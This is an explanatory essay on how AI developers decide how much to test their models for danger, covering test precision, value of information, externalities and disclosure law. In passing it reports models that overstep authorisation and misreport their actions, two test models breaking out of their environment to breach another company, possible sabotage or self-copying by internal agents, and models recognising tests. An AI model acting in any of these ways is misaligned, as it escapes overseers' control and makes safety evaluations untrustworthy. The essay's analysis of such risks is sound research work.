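# How AI developers decide how much to test their own systems for danger

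## What a developer decides when it tests its own system

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train large models, the programs behind chatbots and software agents that carry out tasks on a computer. Training gives a model abilities and tendencies that nobody programmed, and those that could cause serious harm are called *hazards*. For example, a model may know enough biology to help someone make a weapon, or it may ignore the limits that a user sets on a task. Developers look for hazards with evaluations, in which they give the model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. They then fix what they can and test again before deciding whether to release the model.

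A developer largely chooses its own *evaluation effort*, which is the time, staff, computing and outside access it devotes to measuring its system's hazards. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they judge whether a model is dangerously capable, but the developers define the thresholds themselves, and NPR found in September 2026 that no law required testing by outsiders. The effort a developer chooses also determines how well it will know the danger when it decides what to do with the model.

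### From a belief to a decision

Before any test, the developer has a *prior*, which is what it already believes about the hazard, usually from earlier models and outside research. The developer then pays for a *signal*, a test result that gives information about the hazard but may be wrong. After seeing the signal, it can train the model further, let its own employees use it, release it with or without added safeguards, or hold it back. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) lists much the same uses for a result: deciding whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards to deploy with it, and what the next round of safety training should work on.

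OpenAI took several of these steps within a few months in 2026. After internal tests showed that its model Astra was far more capable than anything it had on sale, the company added safety layers to the model's development and release (CNA, *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*). In late September it held back an update, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done, according to the company's head of safety systems in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out nearly two months later (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

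Most large developers write down part of the decision in advance. They set *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found such thresholds in nine. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In biology, "High" means the model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is at "Critical" for cybersecurity and at "High" for biology and AI self-improvement.

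No single test measures whether a novice could build a weapon with a model's help, so developers use proxies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes one procedure. Staff first run evaluations that can scale to many models, with score levels fixed beforehand. A low score helps rule out that the model has reached a capability threshold. A high score does not prove that it has, so the company then weighs evidence that takes more work to gather, such as attacks on the model by human experts and tests by outside organisations. OpenAI adds that it has sometimes treated a model as over the threshold because it could not rule this out. A developer that does this has a reason to test better, because a weak test leaves it paying for safeguards that it may not need.

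### When developers test, and who decides

OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages. During research, staff train and test the model in sandboxes, which are computing environments that restrict what it can reach. During internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. External deployment makes it available to everyone else. A model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next, and OpenAI concedes that its stricter requirements slow down releases.

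The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, describes who is involved. A Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders can recommend deployment, further evaluation or stronger protections. The company's leadership then accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. So the people who would answer for a delayed launch also make the final decision on whether more testing is needed.

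METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued in January 2025 that testing an AI model only before release is too late. Thieves can steal a model as soon as it exists, employees can misuse it, and an agent working inside the company can sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers. A single round of tests before release, which is roughly how car makers use crash tests, suits a product that endangers mainly its buyer. METR asks AI developers to keep testing before release but also to test earlier, at least before wide internal use.

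Events in 2026 support this argument. That summer, two models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their environment and breached another company, Hugging Face, so the danger arose during the test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a milder case. Employees had limited use of OpenAI's model for long tasks, and it failed in ways that the existing evaluations had not captured. The company paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and then restored access.

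### What evaluation effort consists of

Someone first has to design the test, and a poor design can make the rest of the testing useless. Business Standard describes an example from Anthropic in which a user presents a romance scam, step by step, as an attempt to help a widowed relative find a partner. Each question looks harmless, so a test can catch the problem only if it grades the whole conversation rather than single answers. Anthropic recommends bringing in psychologists, biologists or political scientists to write such cases, which costs more than writing a list of forbidden questions.

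*Elicitation* means drawing out a model's full ability in a test through prompting, tools, training or more computing power. A model that fails a task at first may manage it with a better prompt and a code editor, and someone outside the company may discover this after release. OpenAI therefore treats a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. The essay *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* argues that developers elicit too little and so underestimate their models. It also says they publish too little for outsiders to tell by how much, which makes the first claim hard to check.

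Testing also takes computing power. Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* describes a tester at Anthropic in 2024 who launched a thousand copies of a model with one click, each with orders to hack a simulated target. The environments where such agents run have since become a large expense too. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that securing its training and test environments had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Developers also need human baselines, which measure what people achieve without the model or with older tools, because a score on a biology test means little unless one knows how well a novice does with a search engine. Tests may also include expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to obtain dangerous help or break the safeguards, and these specialists are scarce.

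The developer decides how much time and access outside assessors get. OpenAI values these assessors as a protection against "self-confirmation", the risk that a company's own staff find what they expect to find. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days for Astra and received four. According to a voluntary standard among evaluators, at least 20 are often necessary. Some developers now also host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that critics of OpenAI's programme object to its narrow access.

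### How precision grows with effort

*Precision* is how closely a signal tracks the truth. For a numerical estimate, it is defined as one divided by the variance of the estimate's error, and simple sampling arithmetic shows how it changes with effort.

Suppose a developer tests how often a model oversteps its authorisation and counts 10 failures in 100 trials, a rate of 10%. Another 100 trials would probably give a somewhat different count, and the standard error measures this scatter. For a rate p and n independent trials, it equals √(p(1 − p)/n), here √(0.1 × 0.9/100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anything from about 4% to 16%. Halving the standard error to 1.5 points takes 400 trials, and halving it again takes 1,600. Precision, which is 1 divided by the square of the standard error, rises in proportion to the number of trials, from about 1,100 at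 100 trials to about 4,400 at 400. But the margin of error, which is what a manager looks at, shrinks only with the square root of the number of trials.

Comparing two models takes even more trials. Anthropic says that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations. If the old model fails in 10% of 100 trials and the new one fails in 5% of another 100, the standard error of the difference is about 3.7 percentage points, so the 5-point improvement could easily be luck. With 400 trials each and the same failure rates, the standard error falls to about 1.9 points, and luck becomes an unlikely explanation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for working out in advance how large a difference a test can reliably detect, and recommends reporting standard errors beside scores.

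For severe hazards, the developer hopes to see no failures at all, but a clean record only limits how high the true failure rate could be. If that rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. A hundred clean trials therefore rule out only rates above about 3%, and ruling out rates above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 matters at scale, since a model that performs a million tasks a day would fail about 100 times a day. Asking 30,000 short questions is cheap, but running a task 30,000 times is far more expensive when each run occupies an agent for hours in a secured environment.

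All of this assumes that the trials are independent. If the 30,000 runs come from 300 scenarios repeated 100 times each, and the model does the same thing in every repeat of a scenario, the developer effectively has 300 trials and an upper bound of 1%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a correction, the clustered standard error, for tests whose items come in related groups.

Running more trials also cannot fix a test that is poorly suited to detecting the hazard. For a hazard that a model either has or lacks, the useful measure is *sensitivity*, the probability that a test detects the hazard when it is present. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed with the company chiefly over the sensitivity of its alignment assessment, which tests whether the model acts as its makers intend. METR suspected that *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability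 to recognise that it is being tested, had weakened the results, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. If a model behaves well because it recognises the test, 30,000 trials without misbehaviour tightly bound how often it misbehaves in tests but provide little evidence about how it behaves elsewhere.

### When a result is worth paying for

For example, a developer might think there is a 10% chance that its model could seriously help someone build a weapon. Its test catches 80% of hazardous models and raises a false alarm for 5% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be hazardous and 900 harmless, so the test would give 80 true alarms and 45 false ones. An alarm would therefore raise the developer's estimate to 64% (80/125), and a clean result would lower it to about 2% (20/875).

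Now suppose that the developer holds a model back whenever it thinks the hazard is more likely than not. Without the test, it would release. With the test, it releases after a clean result and holds back after an alarm, so the test can change its decision. A bolder developer, one that holds back only if it is at least 70% sure of the hazard, will release whatever the result. The test costs this developer just as much but is worth nothing for the release decision. The *value of information* is the gain in expected payoff from deciding after seeing a signal instead of before, so a signal has value only if some result would change the decision.

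The prior matters as much as the bar for action. A developer that puts the chance of the hazard at 1 in 1,000 should raise it to only 1.6% after an alarm from this test, because nearly all alarms will be false, and it may well carry on. More effort can make a test useful when its result would otherwise not change the decision, though a small improvement may not be enough. If the false alarm rate falls from 5% to 1%, an alarm raises the 10% prior to 90%, which is enough to stop even the bolder developer.

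The *private value* of a test is the value of its information to the firm alone, while its *social value* is the value to everyone affected, including people who never bought the product. Firms' testing choices are *strategic complements* if more testing by one firm raises another's gain from testing more, and *strategic substitutes* if it lowers that gain.

There are four main explanations for how much developers test, and more than one may be true of the same company. The first is that outsiders would bear most of the harm, so a developer stops when another test is no longer worthwhile for the firm, even if it would still be worthwhile for society. The second is that a bad result can hurt the firm, which may have to disclose it to a regulator or a court, or delay a release, whereas a firm that never ran the test has nothing to disclose. The third is that rivals influence the decision. They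 can make a month of testing riskier for the business by threatening to launch first, but what they do and publish can also make testing more rewarding or less necessary. The fourth is that danger is hard to measure, so a developer may badly want to know how dangerous its model is and still find that more staff, computing and time add too little precision to settle the question.

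## The view that developers test too little because others bear the harm

Economists call harm to people who had no part in a decision an *externality*. If strangers would suffer most of the damage from a dangerous product, its maker can measure the risk honestly, act sensibly on the results, and still test too little from everyone else's point of view.

### Who would pay for an accident

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) make this argument in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which they wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. They write that companies "may not be sufficiently incentivised" to invest in reducing potential harms from AI because many of these harms fall on third parties. Their example is someone using an AI system to make intimate images of a person without that person's consent. The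 victim suffers psychological and social harm that is not included in the cost of developing the product. The argument rests on economic reasoning rather than data on company spending, and it covers efforts to reduce harm in general, not only testing.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulators to approve advanced AI systems, makes the same point about large-scale risks, which are spread across whole populations while developers and users take most of the rewards. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the judgments of 272 experts, one anonymous participant blames underinvestment in safety on "privatized profits but socialized harms". The same participant adds that if AI led to human extinction, the developer would never be held liable.

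Developers have a financial reason to prevent harm to their own customers, because customers can refuse to buy. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, presents a formal model of this. In the model, households pay less for an AI product that they expect to harm them, so the developer loses revenue when its product endangers its customers. But a household cannot avoid harm from other people's use by declining to buy, so that harm does not lower the price. As a result, the developer's choices about testing and release differ from what would be best for society. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) similarly finds that market pressure adds to legal pressure mainly for accidents involving a firm's own product and customers.

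Business customers are unlikely to demand enough testing to protect outsiders, since they also bear only part of the loss. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a company that decides how widely to use AI and how much to spend on cybersecurity. If a breach would be costly enough, a more capable system can lead the company to use AI less, because the system needs wider access to data and could do more damage. When outsiders' losses are also counted, using AI less is right for society in a wider range of conditions.

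A developer may bear only a small share of the harm even where the law makes it liable for all of it. Lawyers call a firm *judgment-proof* if it lacks the assets to pay for the damage it causes. If an accident does damage of 200 and the firm is worth 40, the firm loses at most 40, a fifth of the harm. Very large firms may have a different protection. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that companies on which critical sectors depend may take excessive risks if they expect that a government could not let them fail. Bengio and colleagues point out that victims may also struggle to show who is responsible, because the model's developer, the builder of an application and the user may all have contributed.

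### How much a firm and a planner would test

Suppose a developer has built a system that is hazardous with probability 0.1. Releasing it earns the firm $10 billion, and holding it back earns nothing. If the system is hazardous, releasing it does $200 billion of harm. The firm bears a share a = 0.2 of that harm, so it would lose $40 billion and other people would lose $160 billion. The firm's expected payoff from releasing the system untested, in billions of dollars, is 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 6. This is more than it would earn by holding the system back, so without a test the firm would release it.

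The firm can buy a test that detects a hazard with probability q, its sensitivity, and never raises a false alarm. The test costs 5q², so each equal increase in sensitivity costs more than the one before. An alarm occurs with probability 0.1q and proves that the system is hazardous. The firm then holds the system back and earns 0, instead of the 10 − 40 = −30 it would have earned by releasing it. Each alarm therefore saves the firm 30, and the test is worth 0.1q × 30 = 3q on average, before its cost.

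The firm chooses q to maximize 3q − 5q². The slope, 3 − 10q, is zero at q = 0.3. At that level the test is worth 0.9 and costs 0.45, so it raises the firm's expected payoff from 6 to 6.45. The test misses 70% of hazards, but the firm has no reason to improve it. Raising the sensitivity to 0.4 would cost another 0.35 and save only another 0.3 in expected losses.

The firm's choice can be compared with that of a *planner*, economists' term for an imaginary decision-maker who counts everyone's gains and losses. For the planner, releasing the system untested is worth 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −10, so the planner would hold it back. A test can help only if a clean result would justify release. If the planner releases after a clean result and holds back after an alarm, harmless systems contribute 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the expected payoff, and hazardous systems that the test misses contribute 0.1 × (1 − q) × (10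 − 200) = −19(1 − q). The sum is 19q − 10.

This is negative for any q below 10/19, or about 0.53. The planner would then hold the system back whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing. Above 10/19, the test is worth 19q − 10. The planner's gain net of the test's cost keeps rising until q = 1, where it equals 19 − 10 − 5 = 4, so the planner buys the perfect test.

| Sensitivity q | Cost of test | Worth to firm | Firm's gain after cost | Worth to planner | Planner's gain after cost |
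|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0 | −0.45 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 0.25 | 0 | −1.25 |
| 0.6 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 0 | 1.40 | −0.40 |
| 0.8 | 3.20 | 2.40 | −0.80 | 5.20 | 2.00 |
| 1.0 | 5.00 | 3.00 | −2.00 | 9.00 | 4.00 |

A clean result from the firm's test, at q = 0.3, lowers the probability of a hazard from 10% to about 7.2% (0.07/0.97). The firm would release at any probability below 25%, because it gains 10 and risks 40. The planner, who counts the full harm of 200, would release only below 5%. The firm can therefore find an honest but weak test worth paying for, and release the system after a clean result, even though society should still hold it back. An outsider who learns only that the firm tested its system and found nothing cannot tell whether the test was strong enough to justify release.

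Outsiders are better off with the weak test than with none, because without a test the firm would release the system. Each alarm saves society 190, of which 30 goes to the firm and 160 to everyone else. When the firm decides whether to release, the test is therefore worth 19q to society, and 16q of this goes to people who have no say in the size of q. The firm chooses a q of 0.3, which reduces society's expected loss from 10 to 4.75, including the cost of the test.

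The firm has no reason to test if a is 0.05 or less. A hazardous release then costs it at most 10, which is no more than it earns, so it would release even a system it knew to be hazardous, and no test result could change its decision.

Optimism can also lead developers to test too little, so a low level of testing does not prove that externalities are the cause. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers also expect less harm than the rest of society. In the example, a firm that bore the whole harm of 200 but put the chance of a hazard at 2% would value the test at 0.02 × 190q = 3.8q and choose a sensitivity of 0.38, close to that of the firm that bears a fifth of the harm and uses the correct probability.

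Voluntary testing does not refute the view either. Guerreiro and colleagues recall that when they first presented their paper, many people found it implausible that a firm would restrict a release to learn about risks to society. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model, which Guerreiro and colleagues describe as this kind of trial. Developers' published capability thresholds also cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, whose victims would mostly be bystanders. But the firm in the example tests voluntarily too. Refuting the view would require showing that developers test about as much as a planner would, which is hard without knowing the size of the harm.

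### Why a little testing can be worth nothing

In the table, the planner gains nothing from a test with a sensitivity of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, although a very weak test costs almost nothing. Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz studied this pattern in *A Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (1984). They showed that under certain conditions the first small amount of information adds no value, whereas the first unit of most goods is worth the most. So if a larger amount of information is useful, there must be a range over which each further unit is worth more than the last.

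The simplest reason is that a decision-maker usually has only a few options, and each is best over a range of beliefs. Whitmeyer (2024) explains in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* that a signal has no value if it leaves the belief inside the range where it began. The planner starts with a belief of 10% and holds back at anything above 5%. A clean result from a weak test might lower that belief to 9% or 7%, which would not change the decision.

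Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, show that the result can also hold when the decision-maker can adjust an action by tiny amounts. Let θ be the amount of information, with θ = 0 for none, and let a₀ be the best action without information. A slight rise in θ changes the action slightly, but this brings almost no gain because a₀ was already the best choice. The rise also changes how often each signal appears, but while the decision-maker still takes roughly the same action after every signal, it hardly matters which one appears. In symbols, the value of the first unit is

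V′(0) = Σₛ p(s) u(a₀, s) × [Σᵧ π′(y | s)] = 0,

where p(s) is the prior probability of state s, u is the payoff, and π′(y | s) is the rate at which the probability of signal y in state s changes as θ rises from zero. The bracket equals zero because the probabilities of all signals always add up to 1, so a rise in one must come with a fall in others.

As the price of information falls, a buyer in this position jumps from buying none to buying a substantial amount. Chade and Schlee note that people will also tend to specialise in producing information, because small efforts are not worthwhile.

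The firm in the example is an exception, because its test is worth 3q even when q is small. Chade and Schlee describe a case with the same structure, in which one of the signals can appear in only one state, so it proves that state whenever it appears, however rarely. An alarm in the example proves the hazard even if q is only 0.01, and the firm needs an alarm to change its decision. The planner needs a clean result to change its decision, and a clean result from a weak test proves very little, so a weak test has value for the firm but none for the planner.

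False alarms make testing worth less to the firm. Suppose the test also raises an alarm for 5% of harmless systems. The firm loses 10 each time it holds back a harmless system, so the expected cost of false alarms is 0.9 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.45. The test is now worth 3q − 0.45 to the firm if q is above 0.15, and nothing otherwise. If the firm tests, its best choice is still q = 0.3, where the test is worth 0.45 and costs the same amount. With slightly more false alarms the firm would not test, and with slightly fewer it would test at 0.3. A small change in the quality of the available tests can therefore move a developer directly between no testing and moderate testing.

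Later work has narrowed the Radner–Stiglitz result without overturning it. Radner and Stiglitz wrote that the value of a further unit "depends, of course, on the way the quantity of information is measured". Whitmeyer measures that quantity by how far signals can be expected to move beliefs. On this measure, the first unit always has positive value if the decision-maker can choose the most useful test of a given size, but it is almost always worthless if the decision-maker gets the least useful one. For example, the planner would gain from a test that proves a system harmless, however seldom it does so, because every such proof allows a release that the planner would otherwise refuse. Tests of AI systems rarely offer such proof, since a low score may only reflect the testers' failure to draw out what the system can do.

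On the point about measurement, Chade and Schlee reply that changing the units cannot remove the problem if the first unit of information is worth nothing and costs something. They also consider measuring information by the number of independent observations, much as a developer counts trials. In some well-known models, returns then diminish from the first observation on. But in a case that Chade and Schlee construct, each further observation is worth more than the last, no matter how many there have been. They conclude that increasing returns are difficult to rule out in a general model. De Lara and Gilotte's 2007 paper, *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, gives a condition on the signals alone under which the first unit is worthless whatever the decision-maker's aims. If the condition fails, the first unit has value for at least some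 aims.

For AI developers, the value of a little testing depends on the kind of test. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a trial with a limited group of users either reveals something about the risks or reveals nothing, and that the first users add the most to the chance of learning something. Even a small trial has value if what it reveals is enough to change the decision. A few more runs of a noisy test are closer to the case of Radner and Stiglitz, because each result shifts beliefs a little, and possibly none shifts them enough to change the decision.

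### Good tests as a shared good

Even a developer that would pay for every accident can spend too little on tests, because good tests also benefit other people. A *benchmark*, for example, is a standard set of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems. Once someone publishes one, rival developers, customers, researchers and governments can all use it.

Esposito and Zhang (2026) model this view formally in *The Benchmark Ceiling*. They treat a system's score as the sum of its true quality, a systematic bias and random noise. The noise has variance σ²/B², where B is the benchmark's validity, so doubling B cuts the variance to a quarter. Society gains V(B) from the benchmark, but its maker captures only a fraction α of that gain. The maker therefore stops investing when another dollar would bring it less than a dollar, even though that dollar would still bring society more than a dollar.

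For example, suppose a benchmark of quality b costs 10b² to build and is worth 2b to each of ten developers. Together they would gain 20b, and after subtracting the cost, the best quality for the group is 1. A single developer building the benchmark for its own use weighs only its own gain of 2b against the full cost, and chooses a quality of 0.1, a tenth of what is best for the group.

The builder also has to keep paying, because benchmarks become less useful over time. A task distinguishes between systems only if its difficulty is close to what the best of them can do. Esposito and Zhang cite the language benchmark SuperGLUE, on which systems passed human performance within 18 months of its introduction. Tasks can also leak into the data on which developers train their systems, so that a high score partly reflects memorization. Replacement tasks have to be harder, and fewer experts can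 write them, so Esposito and Zhang expect the cost of replacements to rise faster and faster.

Their evidence supports the claim about cost better than the claim about underinvestment. They use data on more than a thousand professionals from micro1, a platform for expert labour, to show that skilled evaluators earn more. But they assume, rather than estimate, that the maker's share α is below 1. Their model also concerns benchmarks that inform the public about the quality of AI systems. A developer that tests whether its own system can help with weapons can use the result to decide on release, so it probably captures more of the benefit than the publisher of a ranking does.

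Trout argues that developers underinvest in safety research in general, partly because it has large upfront fixed costs and partly because others can use the results. The same reasoning applies to working out how to detect a new hazard, which a developer must do before it can run the first test. He also argues that a serious accident at one company could damage the whole industry's reputation, as the 1979 Three Mile Island accident did for nuclear power. A careful developer therefore also protects its rivals without being paid for it. Trout works for a company that insures AI and favours compulsory insurance for major developers, so he has an interest in finding market failures, though his reasoning does not depend on that interest.

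### When information is worth more to the firm than to society

Information can also be worth more to its owner than to society as a whole, and the classic statement of this is Jack Hirshleifer's article *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971). A trader who learns early that a harvest will fail can buy grain cheaply and sell it later at a high price. The trader's profit comes from other people's losses, and if nobody uses the news to grow or save more grain, society gains nothing from it. People may therefore spend too much on getting information, and in principle AI developers could test too much.

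In the example above, a test with a sensitivity of 0.3 is worth 0.9 to the firm and nothing to the planner, which seems to be such a case. The test is worth nothing to the planner only because the planner would hold the system back whatever the test showed. Given that the firm will release the system, the test is worth 19q to society and 3q to the firm.

Hirshleifer's argument applies more directly if a developer uses a good test result to win customers from a rival whose product is no worse. Suppose this brings the firm an extra 7q at the rival's expense. Its total gain is then 10q, and it chooses the planner's sensitivity of 1. So to match the planner, the firm would have to take more than twice as much from its rival as the test saves it in harm. The test would be worth more to the firm than to society only if the firm took more than 16q from its rival, since 16q is the benefit to outsiders.

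A more serious difficulty is that the example gives the firm all the benefits of release, whereas users often gain more from a product than they pay for it. Let the total benefit of release be B. If B is above 20, even the planner would release the system untested, since the expected harm is 20. An alarm then saves society 200 − B, so the test is worth (200 − B)q/10. With B = 100 this is 10q, still far more than the firm's 3q. The two are equal at B = 170, and above that the firm tests more than society would want. A hazard whose harm is only slightly greater than the product's benefits, such as occasional bad advice from a widely useful assistant, could fit this case, but help with a biological weapon seems much less likely to.

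Some developers would also say that they learn more from releasing a system than from testing it beforehand. Guerreiro and colleagues quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that the only way to deal with the risks is "to ship product and learn". They also cite a model by the economist Joshua Gans in which learning from use justifies faster adoption if society can reverse that adoption. When it can, testing before release is worth less to society than the example suggests. But when a developer learns from release, some of the resulting harm falls on users and bystanders, which is again an externality. Some harm also cannot be reversed. For example, a person who has learned from a system how to make a weapon will still know how after the developer withdraws the system.

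## The view that developers can gain by not knowing

The firm in the last section's example could act on its test result without telling anyone, but developers are often less free to do so. If a bad result gets out, sales may fall, or a victim's lawyer may obtain a document showing that the firm knew of the danger. A firm that expects this has a reason to test less. Under stronger conditions, it would even turn down a test that cost nothing.

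In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) analyse the simpler case, in which knowledge becomes less valuable but not worthless. They ask whether *mandatory disclosure*, a duty to reveal whatever a firm has learned about its product's risk, could backfire by discouraging firms from learning anything. They begin with firms that are not liable for the harm they cause, so only customers' reactions matter to them.

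### Why silence does not give a firm away

An older argument implies that a duty to disclose is unnecessary. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. Suppose that five firms sell products that do harm worth 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to a buyer, and that each firm knows its own figure and can prove it. If all five kept silent, buyers would assume the average, 0.2, so the firms at 0 and 0.1 would reveal their lower figures. Buyers would then expect 0.3 from the remaining three, so the firm at 0.2 would reveal its figure, and then the firm at 0.3 would do the same. Only the worst firm would still be silent, and buyers would infer that its figure was 0.4. Economists call this *unravelling*.

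Unravelling requires every firm to know its own risk. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm must pay a cost k to learn its risk, and k varies from firm to firm. Buyers cannot see k, so when a firm says nothing, they cannot tell whether it found something bad or never looked. A firm with bad news can therefore stay silent and be treated like the firms that did not test.

A firm that has not tested its product would like to prove that it is not hiding results, but Polinsky and Shavell assume that it cannot, because an outside auditor cannot establish that a firm does not know something. Yet they also assume that the state can find out what a firm knows, since otherwise the state could not enforce a duty to disclose. They admit some tension between these assumptions, but reply that the state can compel testimony and issue subpoenas.

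### What a test is worth under each rule

For example, if a product's price is p and buyers expect harm h from it, a share 1 − p − h of potential buyers will buy. Production is free, and the true harm is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4. The firm earns the most by charging (1 − h)/2, for a profit of (1 − h)²/4. The profit is 0.25 if buyers expect no harm, 0.09 if they expect 0.4, and 0.16 if they expect the average of 0.2.

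Under mandatory disclosure, buyers infer that a silent firm has not tested, and the firm earns 0.16. A firm that tests must publish the result and earns either 0.25 or 0.09, for an average of 0.17. The test is therefore worth 0.010 before subtracting its cost.

This gain comes from setting the price according to the test result. Without a test, the firm charges 0.4 and sells to 40% of potential buyers. With a test result, it could still sell to 40% by charging 0.6 for a harmless product and 0.2 for a harmful one, and it would earn the same 0.16 on average. It earns more by charging 0.5 and 0.3 instead. Polinsky and Shavell prove more generally that the firm always gains from information in this setting. Firms test less when disclosure is mandatory, but they would all still accept a free test.

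Under voluntary disclosure, a firm publishes good test results and hides bad ones. If few firms test, silence raises little suspicion, so a silent firm still earns about 0.16. A firm that tests earns 0.25 half of the time and 0.16 the other half, an average of 0.205. The test is now worth 0.045, more than four times as much as before.

The value of testing rises further as more firms test, because silence becomes more suspicious. Suppose 100 firms have testing costs spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. Under mandatory disclosure, only the 10 firms with costs below 0.010 test, compared with 62 under voluntary disclosure. About 31 of those 62 find no harm and disclose it. The other 69 firms stay silent, 38 because they never tested and 31 because they have bad news. The expected harm from a silent firm's product is (38 × 0.2 + 31 × 0.4)/69 = 0.29, which is above the average of 0.2 but well below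 the 0.4 for firms with bad news.

| | Mandatory disclosure | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that test, out of 100 | 10 | 62 |
| Firms that publish good news | 5 | 31 |
| Firms that publish bad news | 5 | 0 |
| Average profit with a test, before its cost | 0.170 | 0.188 |
| Profit without a test | 0.160 | 0.126 |
| Value of the test to the firm | 0.010 | 0.062 |

Voluntary disclosure makes testing more attractive. A firm that tests earns more because it can hide a bad result, and a firm that doesn't test earns less because buyers suspect it of hiding one.

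### Why either rule can be better

If firms would test equally often under both rules, mandatory disclosure would be better. Buyers would learn of bad results as well as good ones, and they would not wrongly suspect firms that had never tested. But voluntary disclosure leads more firms to test, and Polinsky and Shavell construct two cases to show that either effect can be larger. In both, 90% of buyers value the product at 5 and 10% value it at 7, while the harm is either 4 or 6. Testing costs half of the firms 0.2 and the other half 1.

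In the first case, the harm is 4 with 80% probability. Firms with cheap tests run them under either rule, so mandatory disclosure does not reduce testing. But under voluntary disclosure, firms that find a harm of 6 keep quiet and sell to people who value the product at only 5. Average welfare per product (buyers' benefits minus harm and costs) is 0.79 under mandatory disclosure and 0.70 under voluntary disclosure.

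In the second case, the lower harm of 4 has a probability of only 25%, and an untested product appeals only to the 10% of buyers who value it most. Under mandatory disclosure, a test is worth 0.175 to a firm, which is less than the cheapest test costs, so no firm tests. Under voluntary disclosure, a test is worth 0.218, so firms whose tests cost less than that use them. A quarter of these firms find the lower harm and announce it, and the other 90% of buyers can then safely buy their products. Welfare is 0.163 under voluntary disclosure, compared with 0.150 under mandatory disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell found no simple condition that determines which rule is better.

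More testing can also be wasteful. In the example with 100 firms, learning the harm would be worth 0.020 to society if everyone who valued the product above its harm bought it, so the 20 firms whose tests cost less than that should test. Mandatory disclosure leads only 10 to do so, because the information is worth half as much to the firm as to society. Polinsky and Shavell prove that this is true whenever demand is a straight line, as it is here. Voluntary disclosure leads 62 firms to test, and many of them spend more on the test than it is worth to society. If a government could order the right amount of testing, it should also require disclosure, because the duty to disclose could no longer discourage testing.

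A similar trade-off arises when a product needs someone's approval. Herresthal (2021), in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, models an applicant who gathers evidence for a decision-maker with a stricter standard for approval. Either the applicant tests in secret and chooses what to show, or the decision-maker watches the tests. Secret testing sometimes leaves both better off. The model could apply to a developer and a regulator, or to a safety team and the executives who decide on a release.

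### Strict liability and negligence

Under *strict liability*, a firm pays for all the harm it causes. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, buyers then don't care how risky the product is, because the firm will compensate them in full. Demand in the example becomes 1 − p, and the harm becomes a cost that the firm pays on each sale. The firm charges 0.5 if it knows the product is harmless, 0.7 if it knows the harm is 0.4, and 0.6 if it has not tested. Its profit is again (1 − h)²/4, so the test is worth 0.010. This is true whether or not the firm must disclose the result, because the result affects buyers only through the price.

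The equivalence fails if buyers can protect themselves, for instance by taking a drug only with meals. In that case, Polinsky and Shavell expect a strictly liable firm to publish even bad news, because its customers' precautions reduce the damages it has to pay.

Under *negligence*, a firm pays only if it took too little care. If courts demand the right level of care in making the product, firms will meet that standard and pay nothing. Buyers then bear the harm again, and mandatory and voluntary disclosure again have different effects.

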